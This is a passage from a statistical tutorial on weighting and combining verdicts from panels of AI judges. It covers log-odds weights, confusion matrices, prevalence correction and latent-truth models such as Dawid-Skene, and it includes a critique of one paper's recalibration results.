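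The prior in the last column keeps the weight positive until there is real evidence of inversion. This seems more sensible for most judges, since few people would choose a judge they thought was as likely to be 20% accurate as 80% accurate. But it would be too optimistic for pairs in which the wrong answer is better styled. The top twenty reward models in *RM-Bench* averaged 46% accuracy on those pairs, so the prior for them should be centred near one half. A reasonable way to choose α and β is to look at how other judges scored on similar items.

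Berend and Kontorovich also ran simulations with panels of five experts. They compared the log-odds weight without a prior, the version with α = β = 1, and a cruder weight, k/m − ½, which can't become infinite. When they drew the experts' accuracies uniformly from 0 to 1, so that half the experts were inverted on average, a simple majority was right 50% of the time. The version with the prior did best at every number of labels, which was guaranteed because its prior matched the distribution of accuracies. The log-odds weight without a prior needed about 60 labels per expert to overtake the crude weight.

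In another simulation, with accuracies chosen to make the crude rule perform as badly as possible, about 13 labels were enough. A panel with fewer than 60 labels should therefore use some form of shrinkage, and there is little reason to omit it when there are more labels.

### Logistic regression on the votes

The alternative is to fit all the weights together. Logistic regression models the log-odds that an item is good as

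b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ,

and finds the values of b and the weights that make the observed labels most probable. This is the same formula as before. If the judges are independent and equally accurate on both classes, the fitted weights approach the log-odds weights as the number of labels grows.

The log-odds rule and logistic regression can differ a lot when the judges aren't independent. Suppose two judges are exact copies, each right 80% of the time, and there are equal numbers of good and bad items. If both pass an item, the probability that it is good should still be 80%. The log-odds rule counts the same evidence twice and gives 94%. Logistic regression would divide a single weight between the copies and give 80%. Its weights are harder to interpret, though, since a good judge can get a negative weight merely because its verdicts overlap with another judge's.

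Logistic regression also needs more labels than the log-odds method. The log-odds method scores each judge separately, so 100 labels provide 100 tests of each judge, however many judges there are. Regression fits all the judges' weights together. With 38 judges and 50 labels, some set of weights will usually fit every label perfectly, even if all the judges are guessing. A penalty on large weights helps, for much the same reason that the Beta prior does.

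Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, measured how much weighting judges can improve answer selection. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer each question many times, then used 33 reward models and AI judges to pick one answer. Combining the scores with weights from logistic regression or a naive Bayes classifier picked a correct answer up to 11.2 percentage points more often than an unweighted average did. Naive Bayes, like the log-odds rule, treats the judges as independent.

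However, they fitted those weights on the true labels of the same items they tested, so the gain is closer to an upper limit than to what a user should expect. When they used only 1% of the labels, accuracy fell by 20.1% on average, which would more than cancel the average gain from weighting.

Regression is even harder when the judges' scores are correlated. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), a regression on the judges' scores did worse than other ways of combining them when the panel was small. One likely cause is that the strongest judges' scores had correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8 with one another, which makes it hard to estimate how much weight each judge should get.

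A more flexible method is to build a table with one row for every possible pattern of votes, and record how often items with that pattern were good. Such a table can represent any relationship between the judges, but seven judges that each pass or reject an item can produce 128 patterns. With 500 labels, each pattern would have about four on average, and many would have none.

*A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) compared such tables with simpler methods, including logistic regression and weights based on each judge's accuracy. It made 20 comparisons, using seven judges, four benchmarks and several label budgets. The simpler methods had the lower error in 16 of them, and in 11 the difference was too large to attribute to chance. On labels constructed to depend on a particular combination of six judges, the table's error fell from 0.224 to 0.061 as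 it received enough labels to cover the patterns. Complicated relationships are therefore worth modelling if they exist, but on the real benchmarks there was usually too little to gain from them.

Zhu and colleagues also recommend holding out some labels to choose between methods, instead of using them all to fit weights. With very few labels, the Beta-prior weights are probably the safest choice. Someone with several hundred labels and a handful of judges can also fit a regression and keep whichever method does better on the held-out labels.

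### Does keeping every judge help?

If the weights can extract information from inverted judges, there seems to be no reason to remove any judge from a panel. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) argues this with a theorem and a large experiment.

The theorem extends Condorcet's argument to judges that are worse than chance. For independent judges with known accuracies and equal numbers of each label, the weighted rule errs with probability at most

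½ × 2√(p₁(1 − p₁)) × 2√(p₂(1 − p₂)) × … × 2√(pₘ(1 − pₘ)).

Each factor is below 1 unless p is exactly one half, so every inverted judge lowers the bound. In the three-judge example, including the inverted judge lowers the bound from 36.7% to 31.7%. The true error is 15.5%, so the bound is loose. Adding a judge also can't make the best achievable probabilities worse.

Li tested this on four benchmarks of answer pairs:

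| Benchmark | Pairs | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 350 | 38 |
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 104 |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 | 174 |
| LLMBar | 419 | 53 |

Li estimated the weights on half the pairs, using the Beta prior with α = β = 1, and tested them on the other half. Li repeated this over 100 random splits and compared the full panel with the three, five or ten judges most accurate on the first half.

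At first, the smaller panels were more accurate. On JudgeBench, a majority vote of all 38 judges was right 70.4% of the time. Weighting the votes by log-odds raised this to 73.9%, and keeping only the top three judges raised it to 80.3%. On RewardBench, the corresponding figures were 90.2%, 93.6% and 95.7%.

The full panel was also badly overconfident. Li measured this with the log loss, the average of −log(q), where q is the probability the panel gives to the right answer. The full panel's loss on JudgeBench was 1.224, which is worse than the 0.693 it would have got by saying 50% every time. It was at least 90% confident on 87% of the pairs, but right on only 77.7% of those.

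The theorem assumes that the judges are independent, and these were not. Many were related models, so weighting them by accuracy counted their shared mistakes several times. Better estimates of each judge's accuracy wouldn't have solved the problem. On the four data sets that Kohli studied, weighting judges by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one, even when the accuracies were calculated from the true labels.

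Li then added a recalibration step, which adjusts the panel's probability for each pair using a three-parameter curve fitted to the labels. This reversed the result. On JudgeBench the full panel's loss fell to 0.016, compared with 0.019 for the top three or the top five. The full panel also beat the top three and the top five on the other benchmarks, except that on LLMBar the top ten did about as well as all 53. Li concludes that developers with labelled data should keep weak judges and recalibrate.

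### Testing the 0.016

A loss of 0.016 means the panel gave the right answer a probability of about 98% on average. That is hard to believe when the votes were right 74% of the time.

If the panel prefers the wrong answer on a pair, it gives the right one a probability below one half, so its loss on that pair is at least 0.693. A panel that is wrong on 26% of pairs must therefore have an average loss of at least 0.18, while one with an average loss of 0.016 can be wrong on at most 2.3%. So the recalibration must have changed the preferred answer on about a quarter of the pairs, as well as correcting the panel's confidence.

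The appendix confirms that it did. Recalibration raises accuracy on JudgeBench from 74% to between 99.9% and 100%, depending on how the labels are divided. It also raises the accuracy of a simple majority vote from 70.4% to 100%. But the recalibration step receives only one number per pair, the panel's combined score. If the panel gives the first answer a score of 30% on two pairs, and the first answer is better in only one of them, no adjustment of that score can get both right.

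The most likely explanation is how the labels were coded. According to the appendix, a verdict counts as correct when it matches the side with the right answer. If votes are recorded as 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, the true label is 1 on every pair, and the recalibration only needs to learn to output 1 every time.

Li never states that the labels were coded this way, but other results in the appendix are hard to explain otherwise. Two more flexible recalibration methods reach a loss of 0.001 on all four benchmarks, the lowest possible when probabilities are capped at 0.999. Li also reports that these methods turn different panel scores into the same value, which leaves the correlation with the original scores undefined. This happens when every pair gets the same probability. Li attributes these results to overfitting and advises against using the methods. But a single probability can't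 fit a mixture of 0s and 1s, even on the data used for fitting, so a loss of 0.001 is possible only if practically all the labels are the same.

The recalibration penalizes moving far from the original probabilities, which keeps it from raising them all the way to 1. With the penalty Li used, a panel with no information that always says 50% would have a recalibrated loss of about 0.025 if every label were 1. The simple majority's recalibrated loss was between 0.020 and 0.023, so most of the apparent improvement over 0.693 requires no knowledge of which answer is better.

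Two checks in the appendix don't rule this out. In the first, Li replaced the true labels with random ones, and the loss rose to between 0.70 and 0.75. That would happen whether or not the original labels were all 1, because random labels are a mixture of 0s and 1s, so answering 1 every time no longer works. In the second, recalibration left the ranking of the pairs almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.94. The decisions could still have changed, because raising every probability above one half changes many decisions without changing the ranking much.

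The figure of 0.016 is therefore not evidence that a full panel identifies better answers. Neither are the small differences between panels after recalibration, such as 0.016 against 0.019, which probably reflect how easily the curve can push each panel's scores towards 1. The finding that about 30 labels are enough for recalibration has the same problem, because learning a constant takes few labels.

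The results from before recalibration are still usable because the log-odds rule treats the two answers symmetrically, so recoding every right answer as 1 doesn't affect its accuracy. The results from temperature scaling, a simpler kind of recalibration that Li also tried, are usable for the same reason. Temperature scaling divides all the panel's log-odds by one number, which can make the panel less confident but can't change which answer it prefers.

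With temperature scaling, the full panel's loss was about 0.55 on JudgeBench and 0.23 on RewardBench. The top three judges had lower losses, 0.50 and 0.20, without any recalibration. On these two benchmarks, the results favour keeping a few good judges, but they don't show that three is the right number. The 32 JudgeBench judges had accuracies from 54% to 84%, so the top three, at 80.3%, may have done worse than the best judge alone.

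Anyone repeating the experiment can avoid the problem by shuffling the order of the two answers and labeling each pair 1 if the first answer is better and 0 if the second is. About half the labels will then be 0, and a constant prediction will score no better than 0.693.

Although the paper's title suggests keeping every judge, Li's appendix recommends filtering out any judge whose accuracy on the labelled items is more than two standard errors below one half, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) for n labels. The theorem, however, implies reversing such a judge's answers rather than discarding them.

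On LLMBar, two small models from 2024 may be inverted judges. Gemma 2 9B was right on 41% of the pairs and Mistral 7B on 45%. With about 210 labels, half the benchmark, the cut-off for filtering is roughly 43%, so the rule would remove Gemma and keep Mistral. The number of judges tested probably doesn't explain Gemma's low score. It is 3.7 standard deviations below chance on about 417 pairs, and if 53 judges guessed at random, the probability that any of them would land that far from 50% is about 1%. Gemma therefore looks like a real inverted judge, at least on LLMBar, which includes pairs meant to mislead judges.

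Removing Gemma would lose little. Its log-odds weight is −0.36, so with its votes reversed it is equivalent to a judge with 59% accuracy. On the hypothetical panel with judges of 80% and 70% accuracy, a vote with that little weight would never change the decision.

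## Using a full confusion matrix for judges with one-sided errors

The log-odds weight assumes that a judge is equally accurate on good and bad items, but many AI judges are much more accurate on one kind than the other. For a judge that passes nearly everything, a weight based on a single accuracy figure can have the wrong size or even the wrong sign.

If only 20% of outputs are good, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25 grades 0.2 × 0.96 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 39.2% of them correctly. Its log-odds weight would be log(0.392/0.608), or −0.44, so the panel would count its votes in reverse. But its J is 0.96 + 0.25 − 1 = +0.21, so it passes good outputs more often than bad ones.

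Reversing this judge would raise its accuracy to 60.8%, but only because it would reject more outputs in a set where most are bad. Rejecting every output would give 80% accuracy. The reversed judge would also pass the outputs that the original judge rejected, and only 3.8% of those are good.

The same judge would be right 90.7% of the time if 92.5% of the outputs were good, as in the student feedback data. Its accuracy can therefore move from 39% to 91% without any change in how it judges.

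### Giving each verdict its own weight

The solution is to weight passes and rejections separately. A verdict multiplies the odds that an item is good by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that verdict on a good item divided by its probability on a bad one. In logarithms, a verdict adds

- log(sensitivity / (1 − specificity)) if it is a pass, and
- log((1 − sensitivity) / specificity) if it is a rejection.

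As with the log-odds weights, the panel starts from log(π/(1 − π)) and adds one number for each judge, assuming independent errors.

For the judge above, a pass adds log(0.96/0.75) = 0.25 and a rejection adds log(0.04/0.25) = −1.83. The rejection carries about seven times as much evidence. When 20% of outputs are good, a pass raises the probability that an output is good to only 24%, and a rejection lowers it to 4%.

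The table compares three imaginary judges that all have a J of 0.21.

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | A pass adds | A rejection adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −1.83 |
| Balanced | 0.605 | 0.605 | 0.43 | −0.43 |
| Strict | 0.25 | 0.96 | 1.83 | −0.25 |

Balasubramanian and colleagues write the same rule as a weighted vote. If V is 1 for a pass and 0 for a rejection, the weight on V is the difference between the two numbers:

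w = log(sensitivity × specificity / ((1 − sensitivity) × (1 − specificity))).

This weight is positive exactly when J is positive. To see why, note that w is positive when

sensitivity × specificity > (1 − sensitivity) × (1 − specificity).

The right-hand side expands to 1 − sensitivity − specificity + sensitivity × specificity. Subtracting the product from both sides leaves 0 > 1 − sensitivity − specificity, which is the same as J > 0. The steps are reversible, so a negative J always gives a negative weight. This result doesn't depend on the share of good items, so J is a safer guide than accuracy when deciding whether to reverse a judge.

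Using two numbers per judge can also make a weak judge useful. Suppose the lenient judge joins two independent judges that are right 80% and 70% of the time, and half the items are good. The lenient judge's overall accuracy is 60.5%. A log-odds weight based on that figure is too small to change any decision, so the panel follows its best judge and is right 80.0% of the time. With separate weights for the lenient judge's passes and rejections, its rejection overrules a pass from the best judge unless the third judge also passes the item. This raises the panel's accuracy to 81.3%.

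Weighting individual verdicts requires both rates, but J alone is still a good way to choose a judge for comparing models. Collot and colleagues describe two judges of safety violations, tested on a set where 8.3% of the responses broke the rules. One judge had a J of 0.61 and an accuracy of 85%, and the other had a J of 0.49 and an accuracy of 90%. Choosing by accuracy would have selected the judge that was worse at separating violations from acceptable responses.

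### Judges that almost never reject student feedback

In the student feedback data from Jain and colleagues, the whole panel of fourteen judges was lenient. The judges had also written the feedback, and experts labelled 5,973 comments from six of them.

Most of these judges passed nearly everything, but Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 53.5% of the invalid comments. It also passed only 83.8% of the valid ones, the lowest sensitivity of the fourteen. Jain and colleagues count this as poor judging, but Gemini's J of 0.37 is higher than that of a judge that passes 96% of valid comments and rejects 25% of invalid ones. Gemini's overall accuracy was lower only because invalid comments were so rare.

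A majority vote rejects few invalid comments when most of the judges pass most of them. In Jain and colleagues' panel of fourteen judges, it rejected 19.2%. They therefore tried a minority veto, in which the panel rejects a comment as soon as a set number of judges do. The best threshold, four judges, rejected 30.9% of the invalid comments and still passed 95.5% of the valid ones.

The per-verdict weights lead to almost the same rule. For fourteen independent judges with rates of 0.96 and 0.25, and 92.5% valid comments, the weighted total turns negative at three rejections. It would take two rejections if half the comments were valid, and one if 20% were. Anyone using a veto should therefore set the threshold for their own task rather than default to four.

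The veto worked much less well than it would have with independent judges. If each judge independently caught a quarter of the invalid comments, at least four would catch a given invalid comment 48% of the time, and all fourteen would miss it only about 2% of the time. In fact, more than a quarter of the invalid comments got past all fourteen judges (Jain and colleagues give 26% in one place and 29% in another), and no rule based on counting rejections can catch a comment that no judge rejected.

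The study mainly aimed to estimate what share of each writer's comments were valid. The worst single judge was off by 17.6 percentage points for one writer. After data cleaning, the largest error was 4.8 points for the majority vote and 2.8 points for the veto.

Part of the veto's success comes from errors that cancel out. The veto has a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 30.9%, so it wrongly passes about as many comments as it wrongly rejects when about 94% of comments are valid. Five of the six writers had rates close to 94%. For a writer whose comments were only 70% valid, the veto's estimate would be about 88%.

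Jain and colleagues also tried to correct the judges' leniency directly. They modelled the share of writer i's comments that judge j passes as

gᵢ × sensitivityⱼ + (1 − gᵢ) × (1 − specificityⱼ),

where gᵢ is the share of that writer's comments that are valid. This gives 42 unknowns, one for each writer and two for each judge, and 196 observed pass rates. They fitted the unknowns to the pass rates, with penalties for departing from the values known from expert labels. The penalty on specificity was ten times the penalty on sensitivity.

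Without any expert labels, the largest error was 15.8 points, because a high pass rate can result from either good comments or lenient judges. With labels for one writer, the method matched the best veto. With labels for five writers, the error on the sixth was 1.2 points.

Jain and colleagues call this a twofold improvement over the best voting rule, but the comparison is probably too favourable to the regression. Each test fits the regression on five writers and predicts the sixth, so 1.2 is the average of six errors, while the veto's 2.8 is the worst of six. Guessing that each writer matches the average of the other five, without using the judges at all, would give an average error of 2.3 points. The regression roughly halves that error, which is a real but smaller achievement.

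The method also assumes that a judge's two rates are the same for every writer, but the veto results suggest they weren't. With constant rates, the veto's estimate for GPT-4, whose comments were valid only 86.5% of the time, would have been about 5.4 points too high. The veto's largest error for any writer was 2.8 points, so the panel must have judged GPT-4's comments differently from other writers'.

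### Judging research proposals

Newer models show the same leniency on a very different task. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models whether research proposals were methodologically sound. They built 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, by extracting each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan and leaving out the results. They labeled a proposal sound if the conference reviewers had given the paper a clearly high score for soundness, and unsound if the score was clearly low.

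On average, the models approved 74.0% of the unsound proposals and 91.8% of the sound ones. Ho and colleagues then tried a stricter prompt that told the models to answer "low soundness" unless the proposal was clearly strong. The table gives results for five of the twelve models, with J calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Standard: sound passed | Standard: unsound rejected | Standard: J | Strict: sound passed | Strict: unsound rejected | Strict: J |
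|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74.6% | 64.6% | 0.39 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 28.2% | 0.25 | 66.4% | 72.2% | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.1% | 19.7% | 0.18 | 60.4% | 76.4% | 0.37 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 99.4% | 2.0% | 0.01 | 76.1% | 39.3% | 0.15 |
| Kimi-Linear 48B | 84.6% | 13.8% | −0.02 | 47.0% | 50.3% | −0.03 |
| Average of all twelve | 91.8% | 26.0% | 0.18 | 36.2% | 80.1% | 0.16 |

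The strict prompt cut false approvals from 74.0% to 19.9%, but the average J barely changed because the prompt mostly replaced false approvals with false rejections. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash got better at telling the two kinds of proposal apart, but GPT-5.4, which had been the best judge, rejected everything.

Changing a judge's prompt also changes how informative its approvals and rejections are. Under the standard prompt, a rejection from Opus 4.6 divides the odds that a proposal is sound by about ten, while an approval multiplies them by only 1.35. Under the strict prompt, a rejection divides them by 2.1 and an approval multiplies them by 2.4. A judge's confusion matrix therefore needs to be estimated again whenever its prompt changes.

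Kimi-Linear has a negative J under both prompts, but this isn't good evidence of inversion, because the 95% interval for the standard prompt runs from about −0.06 to 0.03. The judge's verdicts are close to useless whether taken as given or reversed, even though its accuracy under the standard prompt was 55%.

The reviewers had read the full papers, including the results, so their scores are an imperfect guide to whether the plan alone was sound. To check this, Ho and colleagues had twelve machine learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals without seeing the results. The models still approved an average of 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound.

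Some panels lean towards rejection. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) describes a panel of seven judges whose errors in close votes were mostly false rejections. It had more strict judges than lenient ones, and the strict judges tended to be less accurate. A veto would have made this panel worse. The paper recommends checking each judge's confusion matrix on a labelled sample before using the panel, which would show the direction of its errors.

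Judges with opposite biases can complement each other, because a lenient judge's rejections and a harsh judge's passes are both informative. *BayesJudge* (2026), which uses AI judges to help estimate the confusion matrices of human graders, simulated two weak judges, one favouring the first of two answers and the other favouring the second. Pairing them gave an error of 0.082 in the estimated matrices, compared with 0.110 and 0.130 when each was paired with a strong, unbiased judge instead. Real judges may not have such neatly opposed biases.

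### More than two categories

When a judge sorts outputs into several categories or grades them from 1 to 5, reversing its vote doesn't make sense, because knowing that "category B" is wrong doesn't identify which of the others is right. A full confusion matrix can provide that information if the judge's mistakes follow a pattern.

Suppose an imaginary judge sorts answers into three equally common categories and usually swaps the two kinds of error:

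| True category | Labelled correct | Labelled factual error | Labelled reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Factual error | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Reasoning error | 10% | 80% | 10% |

This judge is right 36.7% of the time, barely better than the 33.3% expected from guessing. But when it reports a reasoning error, the answer has a factual error 84% of the time. Swapping its "reasoning error" and "factual error" labels raises its accuracy to 83.3%.

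Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy for judging with several categories. This is the share of each category that the judge labels correctly, averaged across categories. A judge whose balanced accuracy is at chance level gives no information when there are two categories, but the example shows that such a judge can still be informative when there are three, so it is worth inspecting the whole matrix before discarding a judge.

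To combine a panel's verdicts, we multiply each category's share of items by every judge's probability of giving the verdict it gave if the item belongs to that category. The category with the largest product is the most probable one, again assuming independent errors.

A full confusion matrix requires estimating many rates. With L categories, each row of the matrix adds up to 1, which leaves L(L − 1) free numbers per judge. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (Li and Yu, 2014) compares this with two simpler models. One uses a separate accuracy for each category and spreads the judge's mistakes evenly over the other categories. The other uses a single accuracy for all categories.

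| Categories | Full matrix | One accuracy per category | One accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 20 | 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 90 | 10 | 1 |

With a full confusion matrix for each judge, a panel of fourteen judges using five grades would need 280 rates. The simpler models need far fewer, but neither can represent which categories a judge confuses. Li and Yu warn that the full matrix often overfits small data sets, meaning it fits accidents of the sample.

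Liu and Wang (2012), in *TrueLabel + Confusions*, met this problem at Microsoft, where trained people rated how relevant web pages were to search queries. They had 6,008 ratings of 48 items from 148 raters on a five-level scale, so full matrices would have required 2,960 rates. Forcing all the raters to share one matrix was too rigid. A compromise worked better, in which each rater had a separate matrix but a prior pulled it towards mostly correct ratings. (They fitted these matrices from the ratings alone, without using the true labels.)

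Liu and Wang's prior works like adding four imaginary correct ratings to each row and one imaginary rating to each of the other columns in that row. If a judge swaps two grades, the estimated chance of the swap exceeds that of a correct grade only after four consecutive swapped items. They also suggest giving more weight to expected confusions, or to confusions between neighbouring grades, since a judge is more likely to mistake a 4 for a 5 than for a 1.

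The matrix should at least contain no zeros, which cause the same trouble as infinite weights. If a judge never gave a 5 to any of the twenty labelled items that deserved a 1, a single 5 from that judge would rule out a true grade of 1. Adding a small number to every cell count prevents this. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) adds 0.5 when fitting matrices for AI judges. With five grades and twenty items, that raises the estimated chance of such a 5 from zero to 0.5/22.5, or 2.2%.

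Splitting the items further quickly increases the number of labels needed. Kohli used 1,000 labelled items to estimate a three-by-three matrix for each judge at three levels of difficulty, or 18 rates per judge. If the categories are equally common, that gives about 110 items per row, which is ample. With 100 labels, each row would have had about 11. When labels are this scarce, Lee and colleagues suggest merging rarely used categories or allowing confusion only between neighbouring grades.

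### Estimating a pass rate instead of labelling items

Often the goal is only to estimate how many outputs are good. A judge that is too inaccurate to label individual outputs can still help with this, because if we know its error rates, we can correct the count for them.

The introduction gave the share of outputs a judge passes as (1 − specificity) + J × x, where x is the true share of good ones. Solving for x gives

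x = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / J.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and Lee and colleagues adapted it to AI judges. If 20% of the outputs in a set are good, the lenient judge, which passes 96% of good outputs and fails 25% of bad ones, would pass 79.2% of the set. The correction gives (0.792 + 0.25 − 1)/0.21 = 0.20, which is the true share, even though any single output this judge passes is still probably bad.

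The formula needs no change for an inverted judge. The inverted judge from the introduction, with a sensitivity of 0.30 and a specificity of 0.40, would pass 54% of the same outputs, and (0.54 + 0.40 − 1)/(−0.30) is again 0.20. Lee and colleagues assume a positive J in their main derivation, but the algebra only requires a nonzero J. Reversing the judge's verdicts before applying the formula would give the same result.

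When there are several categories, the correction multiplies the judge's observed distribution of labels by the inverse of its confusion matrix. This works whenever the matrix has an inverse, so it can also handle a judge that swaps categories. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that rated 1,000 conference papers on a six-point scale and favoured the middle. It gave 312 papers a "weak accept" when the true number was 250. Correcting with 200 labelled papers reduced the count to 264, but the results varied about five times as much from run to run.

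That extra variation is the main weakness of the method. Dividing by J magnifies every error in the observed pass rate and in the two estimated rates. For n judged outputs, m₁ labelled good items and m₀ labelled bad ones, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − x)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + x² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J²,

where p is the observed pass rate. The table applies this formula to imaginary judges with equal sensitivity and specificity, 100 labelled items of each kind, an unlimited number of judged outputs and a true share of 20%.

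| Sensitivity and specificity | J | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | ±4 points |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | ±11 points |
| 0.65 | 0.30 | ±26 points |
| 0.55 | 0.10 | ±80 points |
| 0.35 | −0.30 | ±26 points |

An inverted judge is as useful here as a normal one equally far from zero. The margin for the lenient judge is 33 points. If people labelled 200 randomly chosen outputs without the judge, the margin would be about 6 points, so only the first judge in the table is worth using this way.

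Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge beats human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, J must be at least 0.71, or an accuracy of about 85%. They tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, and none was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

Choosing which items to label can reduce the noise. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing the labels between good and bad items that assumes both rates are close to 1. For the lenient judge, this rule would divide 200 labels almost equally and leave the margin at 32 points. Minimizing the variance formula directly would assign about 180 labels to bad items, which account for nearly all of the uncertainty, and reduce the margin to 25 points.

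PPI++, which Fiedler compared with the correction, is a steadier alternative. It takes the share of good outputs in the labelled sample and adds λ times the difference between the judge's pass rate on all outputs and its pass rate on the labelled ones. The best λ shrinks towards zero as J does, so a useless judge has no effect on the estimate, and an inverted judge gets a negative λ. For the lenient judge, λ would be 0.20, and using the judge would improve the estimate only about as much as adding nine labels to the existing 200.

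PPI++ needs a labelled sample that represents the outputs under evaluation. The correction can instead reuse labels from another model with a different share of good outputs, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Lee and colleagues simulated changes in that share and found that, of the methods they tested, only the correction remained unbiased.

But when J is small, small changes in a judge's rates can cause large errors in the corrected estimate. If the lenient judge's specificity were 0.20 on a new model's outputs instead of 0.25, it would pass 83.2% of them. The corrected estimate would then be that 39% were good, when the true share was still 20%.

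Fiedler found a real case of this on biology questions, where Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that assumed the judge had the same error rates on both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval from −49 to −19. Estimating separate error rates for each model avoided this false confidence, but the interval ran from −64 to +53. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the gap, at 14.9 points.

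If a known feature such as length causes the change, Lee and colleagues recommend a separate confusion matrix for each group of outputs. For example, if a new model wrote only long answers and 70% of them were good, the imaginary judge that was inverted only on long answers would pass 39% of the answers. Correcting that figure with the judge's overall rates would give 16%, while correcting it with the judge's rates for long answers would give 70%.

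## Estimating judge reliability when no answers are known

A panel's verdicts on unlabelled items are enough to estimate how reliable each judge is, provided that the judges' errors are conditionally independent given the true answers. Two judges' verdicts can then be correlated only because both depend on the truth, so the size of the correlation shows how closely the two judges follow it.

Latent-truth models treat the true labels as unobserved and infer them together with each judge's reliability. Agreement alone can't distinguish a set of judges from the same set with every judge's answers reversed. All latent-truth models share this weakness, which is called the sign ambiguity.

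### Working backwards from three correlations

In the simplest case, half the items are good and half are bad, and each judge is equally accurate on both kinds. The truth and each vote are +1 for good and −1 for bad. A judge with accuracy p has strength a = 2p − 1, which equals J in this case.

A vote times the truth is +1 when the judge is right and −1 when it is wrong, so the average of this product is the judge's strength. If we multiply two judges' votes with each other, the truth cancels out, because its square is always 1. With independent errors, this leaves

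average of xᵢxⱼ = aᵢ × aⱼ.

The left-hand side is the correlation between the two judges' votes, which anyone can calculate without labels.

The judges in the hypothetical panel from the discussion of log-odds weights are right 80%, 70% and 25% of the time. Their strengths are 0.6, 0.4 and −0.5. The first two judges have a correlation of 0.24, the first and third −0.30, and the second and third −0.20. These pairs give the same verdict on 62%, 35% and 40% of items, respectively.

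Someone who knows only the three correlations can recover the strengths. Multiplying the first judge's two correlations and dividing by the remaining one gives

(a₁a₂)(a₁a₃) / (a₂a₃) = a₁², or 0.24 × (−0.30) / (−0.20) = 0.36.

So the first strength is either 0.6 or −0.6. If it is 0.6, the second must be 0.24/0.6 = 0.4 and the third −0.30/0.6 = −0.5. If it is −0.6, the others must be −0.4 and 0.5. Both solutions give the same correlations, since reversing the signs of both numbers in a product leaves it unchanged. The correlations therefore show that the third judge disagrees with the other two about what is good, but not which side is right.

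The method needs at least three judges that carry some information. If the third judge guessed at random, its correlations with the other two would be zero. The remaining correlation of 0.24 could then be the product of strengths 0.6 and 0.4, 0.8 and 0.3, or many other pairs.

Estimating a judge's accuracy without labels also takes more items than estimating it with labels. For the judge in this panel that is 80% accurate, about five unlabelled items give as much information about its accuracy as one labelled item. Using more items is usually worthwhile, because an extra verdict costs much less than an expert's label.

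### Extending the method to a whole panel

Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, extended this to any number of judges and dropped the requirements that classes be balanced and errors symmetric. They proved that the covariance between the votes of judges i and j is

Jᵢ × Jⱼ × (1 − b²),

where b is the share of good items minus the share of bad ones. (They state this in terms of balanced accuracy, which for two classes is (J + 1)/2.)

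If we put these covariances in a table with a row and a column for each judge, every row is a multiple of the same list of numbers, namely the judges' values of J. Mathematicians call such a table a rank-one matrix. For the hypothetical panel it is:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 0.36 | 0.24 | −0.30 |
| Judge 2 | 0.24 | 0.16 | −0.20 |
| Judge 3 | −0.30 | −0.20 | 0.25 |

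The diagonal entries have to be worked out from the others, because a judge's covariance with itself is just the variance of its votes. The matrix's leading eigenvector is then the underlying list, scaled to length 1. Here it is 0.68, 0.46 and −0.57, or the same numbers with the signs reversed. With real data the rows don't match perfectly, and the eigenvector gives the list that best fits all the pairs.

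The scale is unknown as well as the sign, because covariances alone can't distinguish weak judges on a balanced set of items from stronger judges on a set where most items are good. The eigenvector therefore ranks the judges by J but doesn't give their J values.

Parisi and colleagues also use the entries as voting weights, a method they call the Spectral Meta-Learner. These weights are proportional to J instead of the log-odds. This is a good approximation for judges that aren't far from chance. On the hypothetical panel, these weights give the same decisions as the log-odds weights, as long as the sign is correct.

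### The Dawid-Skene model

The standard latent-truth model comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, which dealt with errors in patient records, where the true answer to a question is often unavailable. The model gives each observer a full confusion matrix and assumes that errors are conditionally independent.

For pass-or-reject verdicts, the unknowns are the share of good items, π, and each judge's sensitivity and specificity. The probability of the votes on one item is

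π × P(votes | good) + (1 − π) × P(votes | bad),

where each conditional probability is a product with one factor per judge. Multiplying this over all the items gives the likelihood, the probability of the whole data set. The aim is to find the values of the unknowns that make the likelihood as large as possible.

This would be easy if we knew the labels, because we could count each judge's errors. It would also be easy to infer the labels if we knew the error rates, because the per-verdict weights do exactly that. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm alternates between these two calculations:

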